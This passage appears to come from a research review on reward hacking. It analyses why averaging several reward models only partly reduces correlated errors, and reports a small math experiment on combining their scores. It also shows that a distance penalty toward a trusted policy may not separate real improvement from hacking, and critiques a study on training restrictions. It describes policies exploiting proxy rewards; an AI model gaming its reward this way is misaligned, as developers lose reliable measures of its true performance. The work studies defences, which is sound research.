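Another approach is to combine several critics. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for example, uses the lowest reward that any of its models assigns. Whether this helps depends on how different the models' errors are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the variance of the average error of J critics, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors:

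σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five critics reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one test with real reward models, averaging four models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would.

They also prove that the critics' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the critics share. If five critics give a padded change 0.80, its true value may be 0.80, or it may be 0.60 and all five scores are 0.20 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as a real outcome, to tell which is true.

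Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Only 36.7% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so no method could have solved more than that. Choosing the answer with the highest average score solved 10.0%, ranking each answer by the lowest score any model gave it solved 10.8%, and the best single model solved 7.5%. No way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average. The answers came from a very small language model that was usually wrong, so stronger models may give different results.

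### Limits on policy change

The usual penalty for moving away from a trusted policy has to be strong enough to prevent hacking but weak enough to allow real improvement. Suppose the trusted policy scores 0, an improved policy scores 10 at a distance of 4, and a hacking policy scores 30 at a distance of 5. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the improved policy beats the trusted one only if λ is below 2.5 and the hacking one only if λ is above 20, so no value of λ makes the improved policy the best of the three.

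Opryshko and colleagues checked how often this happens in their four grid worlds, using two measures of distance and two ways of converting learned values into a policy. In nine of the 16 combinations, the improved policy did not rank first in any of ten runs, whatever the penalty. Only two combinations had a suitable penalty in every run, and even in those the best penalty could differ between runs.

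Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a model closer to its starting point in an initial stage of training made later reward hacking worse. The evidence is weak because they compared only three strengths of the restriction, and three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Their measure of hacking is also hard to interpret because it is supposed to be positive when the proxy reward outpaces true performance, but it was negative for most of training.
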